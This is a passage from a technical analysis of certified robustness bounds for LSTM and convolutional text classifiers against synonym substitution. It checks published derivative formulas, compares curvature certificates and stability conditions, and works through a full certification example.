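$$\sum_j \Big(M_{ij} - \Big|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\Big|\Big)|\delta_j| \;>\; \frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

The left side is the slack in $M$ at this input. It grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the right side grows with the square of that size. The local version is therefore always tighter for small enough changes if $M$ has any slack in the coordinates that move.

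The more coordinates change, the smaller each change must be, because $n$ coordinates give $n$ linear terms but $n^2$ quadratic ones. If every coordinate changes by $r$, the condition becomes $r < 2g/(n\tau)$, where $g$ is the average slack and $\tau$ is the average entry of $T$. A synonym at the maximum distance of 0.5, with the change spread evenly over 300 coordinates, moves each by about 0.029, so the average slack has to be more than 4.3 times the average entry of $T$. For 20 such substitutions at once, it has to be more than about 87 times the average entry.

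There is no need to choose between the two bounds. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the segment, the slope in coordinate $j$ is at most $M_{ij}$, and also at most its value at $x$ plus what the curvature can have added by then. Taking the smaller limit at each $t$ and integrating gives

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j |\delta_j| \int_0^1 \min\Big(M_{ij},\ \Big|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\Big| + t\sum_k T_{ijk}|\delta_k|\Big)\,dt ,$$

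which is never worse than the GBM bound. In the tanh example, a change of 3 gives a cap of 2.78, compared with 3 from the GBM and 4.72 from the local version.

### The second derivatives of the LSTM cell

To get $T$ for an LSTM cell, one differentiates the formula for $\partial h_t/\partial x_j$ once more. Let $w^{(o)}_j$ be the weight that connects input coordinate $j$ to the output gate. It is an entry of $\Theta^{(o)}$ for a word coordinate, an entry of $U^{(o)}$ for a coordinate of the previous hidden state, and zero for a coordinate of the previous cell state, which does not feed into the gates. The weights $w^{(f)}$, $w^{(I)}$ and $w^{(g)}$ work the same way. For one entry of the hidden state,

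$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial^2 h_t}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k} ={}& w^{(o)}_j w^{(o)}_k\,\sigma''(T_o)\tanh(c_t) \\
&+ \sigma'(T_o)\tanh'(c_t)\Big[w^{(o)}_j\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_k} + w^{(o)}_k\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_j}\Big] \\
&+ \sigma(T_o)\tanh''(c_t)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_k} + \sigma(T_o)\tanh'(c_t)\,\frac{\partial^2 c_t}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}.
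\end{aligned}
$$

The second derivative of the cell state is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial^2 c_t}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k} ={}& w^{(f)}_j w^{(f)}_k\,\sigma''(T_f)\,c_{t-1} + w^{(I)}_j w^{(I)}_k\,\sigma''(T_I)\tanh(T_g) \\
&+ \big(w^{(I)}_j w^{(g)}_k + w^{(I)}_k w^{(g)}_j\big)\,\sigma'(T_I)\tanh'(T_g) + w^{(g)}_j w^{(g)}_k\,\sigma(T_I)\tanh''(T_g) \\
&+ \sigma'(T_f)\big(w^{(f)}_j e_k + w^{(f)}_k e_j\big),
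\end{aligned}
$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if $x_k$ is the matching entry of the previous cell state and 0 otherwise. The last line comes from the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, because a change of word moves the forget gate.

Bouri and colleagues split these derivatives into six blocks, according to whether each of the two coordinates belongs to the word, the hidden state or the cell state. Three of the printed blocks disagree with the derivation above.

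| Block | Difference from the derivation |
|---|---|
| word and word | none |
| hidden and hidden | none |
| word and hidden | no term in $\sigma''(T_o)\tanh(c_t)$; one weight comes from $\Theta^{(o)}$ instead of $U^{(o)}$ |
| word and cell | no output-gate term, no forget-gate term |
| hidden and cell | no output-gate term, no forget-gate term |
| cell and cell | none |

The general formula in the paper's proof contains the output-gate terms and the term in $\sigma''(T_o)\tanh(c_t)$, but the formulas for the individual cases omit them. The forget-gate term is already missing from the general formula for the second derivative of the cell state.

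The one-number cell from the GBM example, with all weights 1 and all biases 0, gives a check of the word-and-hidden block. In that cell, $v$ and $h_{t-1}$ appear only as the sum $v + h_{t-1}$, so the second derivative in $v$ must equal the mixed derivative in $v$ and $h_{t-1}$. At $v = h_{t-1} = 0.5$ and $c_{t-1} = 1$, the printed word-and-word formula correctly gives $-0.240$, but the printed word-and-hidden formula gives $-0.162$.

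The printed expression for the word-and-cell block is wrong for a one-unit cell with zero biases and all inputs at zero, in which the word has weight 1 in the output and forget gates. Both gates equal 0.5 with a slope of 0.25, and $\tanh'(c_t) = 1$. The output gate contributes $0.25 \times 0.5$ and the forget gate contributes $0.5 \times 0.25$, so the true derivative is 0.25. The printed expression gives 0 because its only remaining term contains $\tanh''(0) = 0$.

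These blocks matter for the paper's argument about interactions because earlier words reach a cell only through the hidden state and the cell state. The interaction between the current word and an earlier one therefore depends on the word-and-hidden and word-and-cell derivatives.

### Loose constants

The paper's procedure bounds each factor and then combines the ranges by interval arithmetic, as for the GBM. For the second derivatives of the activation functions, it uses $|\sigma''| \le 1/6$ and $|\tanh''| \le 4/3$. Both bounds are sound, but they are larger than the sharp values by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Since $\tanh'' = -2s(1-s^2)$ with $s = \tanh(x)$, the largest absolute value occurs at $s = 1/\sqrt3$ and equals $4/(3\sqrt3)$, about 0.770. The maximum for the sigmoid is one eighth of that, about 0.096. Bouri and colleagues use the sharp value for tanh in the convolutional formula.

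The difference can determine whether the second-order bound is useful. Interval arithmetic gives the following entries of $T$ for the word with itself in the one-number cell, over the same box as in the GBM example ($v$ and $h_{t-1}$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, $c_{t-1}$ in $[-1, 1]$). The last column is the cap from the local version when $v$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and the other inputs stay at 0.

| Second derivative used for the cap | Size | Cap |
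|---|---|---|
| Interval bound with the paper's constants | 3.36 | 0.545 |
| Interval bound with sharp constants | 2.33 | 0.416 |
| True maximum over the box | 0.52 | 0.189 |

The GBM alone gives a bound of 0.536, and the actual change is 0.174. The local bound is therefore looser than the GBM bound with the paper's constants and tighter with the sharp ones. The sharp calculation still overestimates the curvature by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 2.4 for the slope, because a second derivative involves a product of more factors, which cannot all reach their limits together.

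Looseness of this kind may also hide the missing terms. If an implementation follows the printed word-and-cell formula in this cell and uses the constant range for every activation, it gets an entry of 2.0, while the true maximum over the box is about 0.35. The entry is sound only because the ranges are loose. The same procedure fails in a cell where the word feeds only the output and forget gates, with weight 1, and $c_{t-1}$ stays within $[-0.5, 0.5]$. There it gives $\tfrac43 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \approx 0.167$, which is less than the derivative of 0.25 at the origin.

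### The convolutional network and max-pooling

A convolutional filter applies tanh to a weighted sum, so its second derivatives contain two weights and one factor $\tanh''$. For coordinate $p$ of the word at position $s$ and coordinate $q$ of the word at position $s'$, the bound is

$$T_{i,(s,p),(s',q)} = \frac{4}{3\sqrt3}\;\max_{l}|W_{i,l,p}|\;\max_{l'}|W_{i,l',q}| ,$$

where $l$ and $l'$ run over the places that the two words can occupy in a window. This is the form that the authors' proof supports. Their printed version has the same indexing slip as the GBM formula.

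Even the corrected formula gives a positive entry to pairs of words too far apart to share a window, though their mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists. The earlier filter spans three words and has all weights equal to 1. If it is applied to a 20-word sentence and each word's one-number embedding changes by 0.1, an entry of 0.770 for every pair of words gives a quadratic term of 1.54. The term would be 0.035 for only the three words in a single window.

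Max-pooling causes a more serious problem. Suppose a filter covers one word at a time, with weight 1, and the sentence has two words, so the output is $\max(\tanh x_1, \tanh x_2)$. At the input $(0.1,\ 0)$ the first word gives the maximum, so the gradient in $x_2$ is zero. If $x_2$ rises by 1, the local version bounds the change in the output by $\tfrac12 \times 0.770 = 0.385$, but the output rises from $\tanh(0.1)$ to $\tanh(1)$, a change of 0.66.

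The bound fails because the slope jumps when $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$. The second derivative does not exist at that point, so no entry of $T$ covers it, and Taylor's theorem does not apply to a segment that crosses it. Bouri and colleagues derive their formula near inputs where the winning window stays the same, then take the largest weights over all windows. This covers the curvature of each window but not the jump in slope between windows. Proposition 1 still holds in this example, with a cap of 1.385, but only because its GBM term is sound without $T$.

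The fix is to apply the local version to each window's response separately, since each is smooth, and take the largest cap, as with the GBM. In the example, the second word's response has a slope of 1 at zero, so the cap is $1 + 0.385$. This cap is sound, but for a change this large it is looser than the GBM's cap of 1.

Bouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They say the S-GBT has limited benefit unless the model uses smooth activations, such as tanh, and average pooling, because the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere with ReLU activations and max-pooling, as in the convolutional model of Bouri and Saoud. Their own experiments use tanh but keep max-pooling.

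For ReLU, the local version has limited benefit and can also give a wrong bound. At an input of $-0.1$ a ReLU has slope 0, so a tensor of zeros would allow no change in the output, yet raising the input by 1 takes the output from 0 to 0.9. The authors also mention models with linear dynamics, where the second derivatives vanish too. For these models a zero tensor is correct and the local version is exact, because the slope of a linear function is constant.

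### Earlier curvature certificates

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) had already used second derivatives to certify image classifiers. Singla and Feizi look for the nearest point where the margin falls to zero, which is hard to find because the margin can rise and fall in complicated ways. Instead of requiring a zero margin, they add a multiple of the margin to half the squared distance from the input and minimize the sum. The distance term curves upward equally in all directions. If the margin's curvature has known bounds, a small enough multiple cannot cancel this upward curve, so the sum has a single minimum that is easy to find. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to a change of class.

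If the lowest point has a margin of exactly zero, the limit is the exact distance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this happened for 44.17% of the test images when a two-layer network was trained to have low curvature, and for 2.24% when the network was not trained this way.

Singla and Feizi compared the average certified radius with the one from CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines.

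| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | normal | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | normal | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | with a curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | with a curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | with a curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

For normally trained networks, the curvature certificate was better with two layers and nearly useless with four. The penalty reversed this and reduced the four-layer network's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point.

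The collapse with depth follows from how curvature builds up. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) bounds a network's curvature by a sum over layers, in which each layer's own curvature is multiplied by slopes of the network's layers. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule for two functions in sequence. If $L$ bounds the slope of a function and $C$ its curvature, both in Euclidean length, then applying $g$ and then $f$ gives a curvature of at most

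$$C_g L_f + C_f L_g^2 .$$

The slope of $g$ is squared in the second term because a second derivative involves two input changes and $g$ scales both. By this rule, ten layers that each have slope 2 and curvature 1 have a combined slope bound of 1,024 and a curvature bound of about 524,000. With slope 1, the curvatures add up to 10, which is why Entesari and colleagues build some of their networks from layers whose slope never exceeds 1.

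Bounding the curvature only near the input, as the S-GBT does with its box, brings limited gains. It raised Singla and Feizi's average radius from 0.501 to 0.585 for a two-layer network with normal training, but a straightforward local calculation brought no significant improvement for deeper networks.

Entesari and colleagues use the gradient at the actual input and solve for the certified radius directly. If the margin over a rival is $m$, the gradient of the margin has length $g$ and its curvature is at most $C$, then no change shorter than

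$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Cm}}{C}$$

can close the margin, and the smallest $r$ over all rivals is the certified radius. Suppose that $m = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $C = 2$, and that the margin's Lipschitz constant is 2. The Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of $0.8/2 = 0.4$, and the curvature certificate gives 0.52. They would be equal at $C = 5$, and above that the Lipschitz certificate is better.

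On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their six-layer fully connected network reached 52.09% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 42.73% for an earlier Lipschitz-based method on the same architecture. The two networks were also trained differently, so the certificate may not explain the whole gap.

These methods summarise curvature in one number, while the S-GBT has an entry for every pair of coordinates. Separate entries help if a substitution mostly moves coordinates with little curvature. But taking the absolute value of each entry discards the signs. If the second derivatives for 300 coordinates all have size $a$ and random signs, the largest curvature in any direction is typically about $35a$, whereas the bound from the tensor is $300a$.

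Curvature bounds can also prove that an attack exists, which a GBM cannot do. Moving a distance $r$ against the margin's gradient reduces the margin by at least $gr - \tfrac12Cr^2$. If that reduction exceeds the original margin, some point within $r$ must have a different class. For one CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues proved this for 645 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 36/255, so robust accuracy could be at most 49.74%. Their certificates showed that it was at least 47.16%. For a text classifier, such a proof would show only that some vector near the input has a different class, and that vector need not correspond to any sentence.

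## From a bound on one layer to a certificate for a sentence

A growth bound matrix limits the change in the output of one part of the network, such as a single LSTM cell or the convolutional layer. Certifying a sentence requires bounding the effect of word changes on the class scores and comparing that bound with the margin. Neither Bouri and Saoud nor Bouri and colleagues write out this comparison, but the missing steps follow from the definitions.

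### The procedure

1. Choose the word-substitution set, and draw a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position.
2. For each position $t$ and embedding coordinate $p$, find the largest change that any permitted replacement $w'$ of the word $w_t$ can cause:
$$r_{t,p} = \max_{w' \in \mathrm{Syn}(w_t)} |v_{w',p} - v_{w_t,p}|$$
3. Carry these changes through the network. The result is a cap $D_i$ on the change in each entry of $z$, the vector that summarises the sentence.
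4. Pass the caps through the final linear layer to get a cap on the change in each margin.
5. Run the network on the original sentence and check that its margin over every rival class exceeds the cap for that rival.

Step 2 loses some precision because it takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, so the vector $r_t$ can be longer than the change from any real synonym. With 8 synonyms, none further away than 0.5, its Euclidean length can reach $\sqrt{8} \times 0.5$, or about 1.41. Multiplying the matrix by each synonym's own changes and taking the largest result avoids this loss. Suppose a row of $M$ is $(1,\ 1)$, one synonym moves only the first coordinate by 0.3, and another moves only the second by 0.3. The coordinate maxima give a cap of 0.6, while taking the synonyms one at a time gives 0.3.

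Steps 4 and 5 need little computation. The scores are $s = Az + a$, so the margin of the predicted class $y$ over a rival $j$ depends on $z$ only through the differences between two rows of $A$. The sentence has a certificate if

$$\sum_i |A_{yi} - A_{ji}|\,D_i < m_j(x) \quad \text{for every rival } j \ne y.$$

Subtracting the rows before taking absolute values can give a much tighter bound. If an entry of $z$ has weight 2.0 for "positive" and 1.8 for "negative", the margin changes by 0.2 times as much as the entry. Bounding the two scores separately and adding the bounds would give a factor of 3.8, which is 19 times too large.

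With ten classes, as in the Yahoo data, each sentence needs nine comparisons. The class with the smallest margin doesn't always determine the result, because another class's weights may differ more from those of the predicted class.

### Why the last LSTM cell is not enough

Step 3 is the difficult one for an LSTM. Both papers compute their bounds only for the last cell in each direction, because the classifier uses the final hidden state. This doesn't give a certificate, though it is reasonable for a training penalty, since all cells in one direction have the same weights.

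Let $M_v$, $M_h$ and $M_c$ be the blocks of the last forward cell's matrix for the word, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state. Then, entry by entry,

$$|\Delta h_N| \le M_v|\Delta v_N| + M_h|\Delta h_{N-1}| + M_c|\Delta c_{N-1}| .$$

The matrix supplies the three factors, but it does not bound $\Delta h_{N-1}$ or $\Delta c_{N-1}$, the changes caused by earlier words. If only the first word changes, $\Delta v_N = 0$, and the whole effect on the forward LSTM comes through those two unknown terms.

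In a one-directional LSTM, the last cell's matrix would cover substitutions of the last word, because nothing before it has changed. In a bidirectional LSTM, it doesn't cover even those, because the backward LSTM reads the last word first and the change passes through every other backward cell before it reaches the output. A change to the first word likewise passes through every other forward cell, and a change to any word in between passes through further cells in both directions. The two last-cell matrices therefore certify no word substitution in a sentence of two or more words.

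### Carrying a change from word to word

To close the gap, one needs bounds on how a deviation passes from one cell to the next. A cell hands on both its hidden state and its cell state, so bounds on the hidden state's derivatives are not sufficient. Let $P_v$, $P_h$ and $P_c$ bound the derivatives of the new cell state with respect to the same three inputs. Bouri and Saoud already compute bounds for $P_v$ and $P_h$ on the way to $M$, and $P_c$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the upper limits of the forget gate. Write $e_t$ for the vector of the largest possible changes in $c_t$ and $h_t$. Then

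$$e_t \le K e_{t-1} + B\,r_t, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} P_c & P_h \\ M_c & M_h \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} P_v \\ M_v \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a hidden size of 64, $K$ has 128 rows and 128 columns. None of its entries is negative, so a larger $e_{t-1}$ can never give a smaller cap on $e_t$. This makes it valid to substitute the inequality for one step into the inequality for the next. The LSTM starts from the same state for every sentence, so $e_0 = 0$, and the result after $N$ words is

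$$e_N \le \sum_{t=1}^{N} K^{N-t} B\,r_t .$$

The last word contributes $B r_N$, the word before it $K B r_{N-1}$, and the first word $K^{N-1} B r_1$. The same calculation with the backward LSTM's weights, starting from the other end of the sentence, gives the remaining entries of $D$.

A single $K$ works at every position only if its boxes contain every word and state that can occur at any position. Recomputing the matrix at each step is usually better. After $t-1$ words, every reachable state lies within $e_{t-1}$ of the state that the original sentence produces. This gives the box for the next cell without a separate estimate of the ranges $\mathbf{H}$ and $\mathbf{C}$. Products of different matrices then replace the powers of $K$.

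Composition also makes some entries that look harmless loosen the bound. For example, Bouri and Saoud's formula fills the block $M_c$ with positive numbers off the diagonal as well as on it. If all 64 entries in a row equal 0.25, the row adds up to 16 instead of the 0.25 from the diagonal entry alone, and the excess feeds into every later cell.

### How the total depends on the length of the sentence

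The sum's behaviour is easiest to see when $K$ is a single number $k$ and every word adds the same deviation $b$. The formula gives the following results after 256 words, the maximum length for the Yahoo questions.

| $k$ | First word's share of the cap | Total cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $2.1 \times 10^{-12}\,b$ | just under $10\,b$ |
| 1 | $b$ | $256\,b$ |
| 1.1 | $3.6 \times 10^{10}\,b$ | $3.9 \times 10^{11}\,b$ |

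With a factor of 0.9, the total stays below $b/(1-0.9) = 10b$ however long the text is. With a factor of 1.1, the bound grows with each word and exceeds 2 on a long enough text, even for a tiny $b$. It is then useless, because the entries of a hidden state always lie between −1 and 1 and so can't change by more than 2.

For a matrix $K$, the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, takes the place of $k$. The powers of $K$ shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. In that case, if no word can change by more than $\bar r$ in any coordinate, the total deviation never exceeds $(I-K)^{-1}B\bar r$. If the spectral radius is above 1, the cap grows exponentially, but this doesn't prove that the LSTM amplifies changes, because the entries in $K$ may just be loose.

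### When control theory guarantees that deviations die out

Control engineers have studied the same question because they use LSTMs to model industrial processes. *LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition on the weights for input-to-state stability, which means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and the effect of the starting state dies out. This property limits the state itself, not the difference between two runs on different inputs, so it doesn't provide a certificate.

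The relevant property is incremental input-to-state stability. If a system has it, two runs whose inputs stay close also have states that stay close, and any difference in their starting states fades. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, proved that an LSTM has this property if a certain two-by-two matrix has a spectral radius below 1. The matrix is a condensed form of $K$ that measures the change in the whole cell state and the whole hidden state by their Euclidean lengths:

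$$A_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o \bar f & \bar o \alpha + \tfrac14 \tanh(\bar c)\,\|U^{(o)}\| \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14\|U^{(f)}\|\,\bar c + \bar I\,\|U^{(g)}\| + \tfrac14\|U^{(I)}\|\,\bar g .$$

Here $\bar f$, $\bar I$, $\bar o$ and $\bar g$ are the largest absolute values that any entry of the gates and the candidate content can take, $\|U\|$ is the spectral norm of a weight matrix, and $\bar c = \bar I \bar g/(1-\bar f)$ bounds the cell state. A change in the previous hidden state reaches the memory through the forget gate, the candidate content and the input gate, and $\alpha$ has one term for each of these routes.

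The condensed matrix can give a tighter or looser bound than the full $K$. It applies the worst forget gate to all units, so one unit with a long memory raises the bound for the rest. But it uses spectral norms, which take account of signs, whereas $K$ contains only absolute values. If a 64-by-64 weight matrix has independent random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, its spectral norm is about $16s$, but the matrix of absolute values has a norm of about $51s$. Both matrices give sound bounds, so a verifier can compute both and use the smaller bound.

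Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, made the condition easier to satisfy. Terzi and colleagues bound the gates by assuming that hidden-state entries can reach 1, but the resulting gate limits imply a smaller range for the hidden state. Feeding that range back into the calculation gives smaller gate limits. This step can be repeated any number of times, and the spectral radius falls with each pass. The tighter ranges hold if the LSTM starts inside them, which it does when its initial states are zero.

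A cell with one-number states shows how much this can matter. Let all four weights on the word be 0.5 and all four on the hidden state 0.35, with zero biases and word values between −1 and 1. For this cell, interval arithmetic gives a $K$ identical to the condensed matrix. Suppose each of 256 words can change by 0.01. The formulas then give these caps:

| Assumed limit on the hidden state | Spectral radius | Cap on the final hidden state's change |
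|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | about 3,100 |
| 0.65, after one pass | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Yoshihara and colleagues also bound the recovery time, which is how long the output takes to return to within a chosen distance of its normal course after a disturbance ends. Replacing a word is such a disturbance, since the words after it stay the same. Their bound depends only on the weights and assumes that the disturbance pushes the state as far as it can go, so it is valid for any replacement but very conservative for a synonym.

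### What stability costs in accuracy

The published experiments do not measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing a stability condition. Terzi and colleagues trained a seven-unit LSTM to model the acidity in a chemical reactor, adding a penalty for violating the condition. The trained network had a spectral radius of 0.95 and a fit of 96.5%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect prediction. Bonassi and colleagues enforced their own condition on a five-unit network for the same kind of process and reported 98%. Neither paper includes a network trained without the condition. The two scores also aren't comparable, because one paper divides the error by the size of the signal and the other divides it by the signal's variation around its average.

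The researchers seem to have expected some loss of fit or accuracy. Terzi and colleagues kept the stability penalty small so that training would not worsen the fit just to satisfy the condition by a wider margin than necessary. Yoshihara and colleagues treat recovery time and accuracy as a trade-off and propose a way to control it during training.

Requiring stability could do more harm on text than on the reactor data, because stability limits memory. In the reactor data, the response to a change in the input lasts only about 30 to 40 time steps. A film review can run to hundreds of words, and its verdict may depend on a sentence in the middle. In a 256-word text, a bidirectional LSTM reads the first and last words close to the end of one of its passes, but a word in the middle is about 128 steps from the end of both. With a spectral radius of 0.95, the cap on a word's influence falls by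 a factor of about 710 over those 128 steps. The bound applies to any change of that word, so it limits the effect of replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" as well as with a synonym.

Bonassi and colleagues' condition is even more restrictive. It requires $(1+\bar o)\bar f < 1$, and their limit $\bar o$ is never below one half, so the forget gate must always stay below two thirds. After 20 words, at most about 0.03% of an old memory entry would remain in the cell state, apart from what returns through the hidden state. A network with $\bar o = 0.61$ and $\bar f = 0.82$, trained by Terzi and colleagues, meets Terzi and colleagues' condition but fails this one, since $1.61 \times 0.82 = 1.32$.

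A certificate for one sentence doesn't require stability for all inputs. The step-by-step version of $K$ uses only the words near that sentence, and the cap may stay small for a short text even if some of the matrices have a spectral radius above 1. Stability matters when the text is long or when a single bound must cover every text.

### Only one window counts in the convolutional model

The convolutional model has no chain of states, so its caps don't grow with the length of the text. As noted earlier, a max-pooled feature can change by no more than the largest change in any single window's response. For filter $i$ with a window of $k$ words, the cap is

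$$D_i = \max_t \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \sum_p |W_{i,l,p}|\; r_{t+l,p} .$$

This is because the window with the largest response after the substitutions had a response at most $D_i$ lower before them. The maximum can therefore rise by at most $D_i$. The same argument with the two sentences exchanged shows that it can fall by at most $D_i$.

Summing $M$ times the change over all the words gives a looser bound, and the gap grows with the length of the text. With 256 equally perturbed words and a width-3 filter that has equal weights at its three positions, the sum is about 85 times too large. At IMDB's 512-word limit, it is about 171 times too large.

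We can tighten the window argument by including each window's response, because a window with a large possible change may respond too weakly to set the maximum. Let window $t$ have response $a_t$ and largest possible change $d_t$. After any permitted substitution, the feature lies between $\max_t (a_t - d_t)$ and $\max_t (a_t + d_t)$. If one window has a response of 0.9 that can change by 0.05, and another has a response of 0.2 that can change by 0.4, the feature stays between 0.85 and 0.95, whereas the simpler cap would allow it to change by 0.4.

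### A complete certificate

As an example, we apply a convolutional classifier with three classes to the sentence "a surprisingly funny film". Each word has a one-number embedding to keep the arithmetic short. The embeddings are 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.1, and replacing a word with one of its listed synonyms changes its embedding by at most 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

The network has two filters of width 2 with ReLU and no bias. Filter 1 has weights 0.5 and 1, and filter 2 has weights 1 and −1. Each window's largest change is the sum of its words' changes, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight.

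| Window | Filter 1 response | Largest change | Filter 2 response | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a surprisingly | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| surprisingly funny | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| funny film | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Max-pooling gives $z = (1.2,\ 0.9)$, with caps $D = (0.25,\ 0.30)$. The final layer computes three scores:

- positive: $2z_1 + z_2 = 3.30$
- neutral: $z_1 + 0.8z_2 + 1 = 2.92$
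- negative: $-z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 3 = 2.25$

The classifier predicts "positive". The weights for "positive" differ from those for "neutral" by 1 and 0.2, so the margin between the two classes can change by at most $1 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.31$. For "negative", the differences are 3 and 0.5, so the margin can change by at most 0.90. The last two columns below show the results of adding $M$ over all the words, and of keeping the window caps but bounding each score separately.

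| Rival | Margin | Cap from windows | Cap from adding $M$ over all words | Cap from separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| negative | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

The window caps are below both margins, so the sentence is certified. With the same network and synonyms, each of the two cruder calculations would have failed to certify it against either rival class.

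In this example the window caps are also exact. If the lists include synonyms with values 0.3 for "surprisingly", 0.8 for "funny" and 0.2 for "film", using all three lowers the margin over "neutral" to 0.07, which is the original margin of 0.38 minus the cap of 0.31. Adding a synonym for "funny" with the value 0.7 would raise the caps to 0.43 and 1.25, and the test would correctly fail, because combining this synonym with the other two replacements changes the prediction to "negative".

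## Training with the bounds and checking the reported results

Neither growth bound paper applies a test like this one to its trained networks. Both add the bounds to the training loss as penalties, then measure how well the resulting networks withstand attacks.

### The two losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.69 if a network gives the correct class 50% and 0.01 if it gives 99%. Bouri and Saoud combine the cross-entropy with the sum of all the entries of $M$:

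$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

Bouri and colleagues keep the cross-entropy at full weight and add a second penalty for the tensor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j,k} T_{ijk}$$

The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how much accuracy on the training data the network can lose in exchange for smaller bounds. The same $\beta$ has a stronger effect in the first formula because it also reduces the weight of the cross-entropy there. Bouri and colleagues got their best results on IMDB with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$.

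For the convolutional network, the second penalty contains no new information about the network. Each entry of $T$ is 0.770 times the product of two entries of $M$ (with both formulas corrected as described earlier), so the sum simplifies:

$$\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} = 0.770\,\Big(\sum_j M_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The curvature penalty is therefore the sum of each filter's squared total sensitivity. It penalizes the most sensitive filters more heavily than the first penalty does, but two filters with the same row of $M$ always get the same penalty.

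### What a smaller sum does and does not mean

Both penalties cover the network only up to the vector $z$ that summarises the sentence, leaving out the final linear layer, so they can fall without making the network more robust. In a convolutional network with ReLU, halving all the filter weights and biases and doubling the weights of the final layer halves the sum of $M$, but every sentence keeps the same scores and the network is no more robust. The weight decay used in training discourages large weights in the final layer, but it doesn't rule out this rescaling. Penalising the cap on the margin, which includes the final layer, would solve the problem.

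This matters for one result that Bouri and Saoud offer as evidence. They report the sum of $M$, which they call total sensitivity, for networks trained on IMDB with and without the penalty.

| Network | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 96.50 | 45.33 | 53% |
| CNN | 10,475.19 | 4,010.16 | 62% |
| S4 | 7,375.00 | 4,218.56 | 43% |

Training clearly reduces the quantity that the loss penalises. The paper doesn't report the size of the final layer's weights or of the margins, so we can't tell how much of that reduction carries through to the class scores.

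The BiLSTM's total is also hard to reconcile with the published formula, which fills the cell-state block with 4,096 positive entries per direction. Even if all other entries were zero, a total of 96.50 would mean that the entries of one block average less than 0.024. Half-open gates and a cell state near zero give an entry of about 0.25. Unless the gates are almost closed throughout the box, the code must compute something smaller than the printed matrix, perhaps only the block's diagonal.

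### The cost of the penalties

On IMDB, Bouri and Saoud's BiLSTM takes 25 seconds per epoch (one pass through the 25,000 training reviews) to train with the penalty, versus 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bound propagation (IBP). For the CNN, the times are 2 and 5 seconds. Bouri and Saoud don't report times for standard training, but the penalty adds at most 25 seconds per epoch for the BiLSTM.

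Much of the GBM penalty's saving over IBP comes from bounding only the last LSTM cell in each direction, which is also why the penalty doesn't yield a certificate. IBP passes bounds through every cell, up to 512 per direction, to get bounds on the class scores.

The tensor for one LSTM cell has 11.7 million entries, 428 times as many as the matrix. Storing them as 32-bit numbers takes about 47 megabytes, and interval arithmetic needs several such arrays for each direction. These fit easily on the 80-gigabyte graphics processor that Bouri and colleagues used. They describe their method as lightweight but report no training times.

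For the CNN, storing the tensor would be impossible. With 512 words and 128 filters for each of the three window widths, the tensor has about $9 \times 10^{12}$ entries, which would take up 36 terabytes. The formula with the squared row sums needs only the matrix, so the tensor never has to be stored.

### The experiments

Both papers use two datasets. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, in two classes. Yahoo! Answers has 1.4 million training questions and 50,000 test questions, in ten classes. The networks are a BiLSTM and a CNN on top of GloVe embeddings.

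Three attacks try to change each prediction by replacing words:

- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which replaces words one at a time, takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet.
- GA (genetic attack), a genetic algorithm like the one Jia and colleagues used, takes replacements from embeddings that keep antonyms apart.
- PSO (particle swarm optimisation), which searches over combinations, takes replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning.

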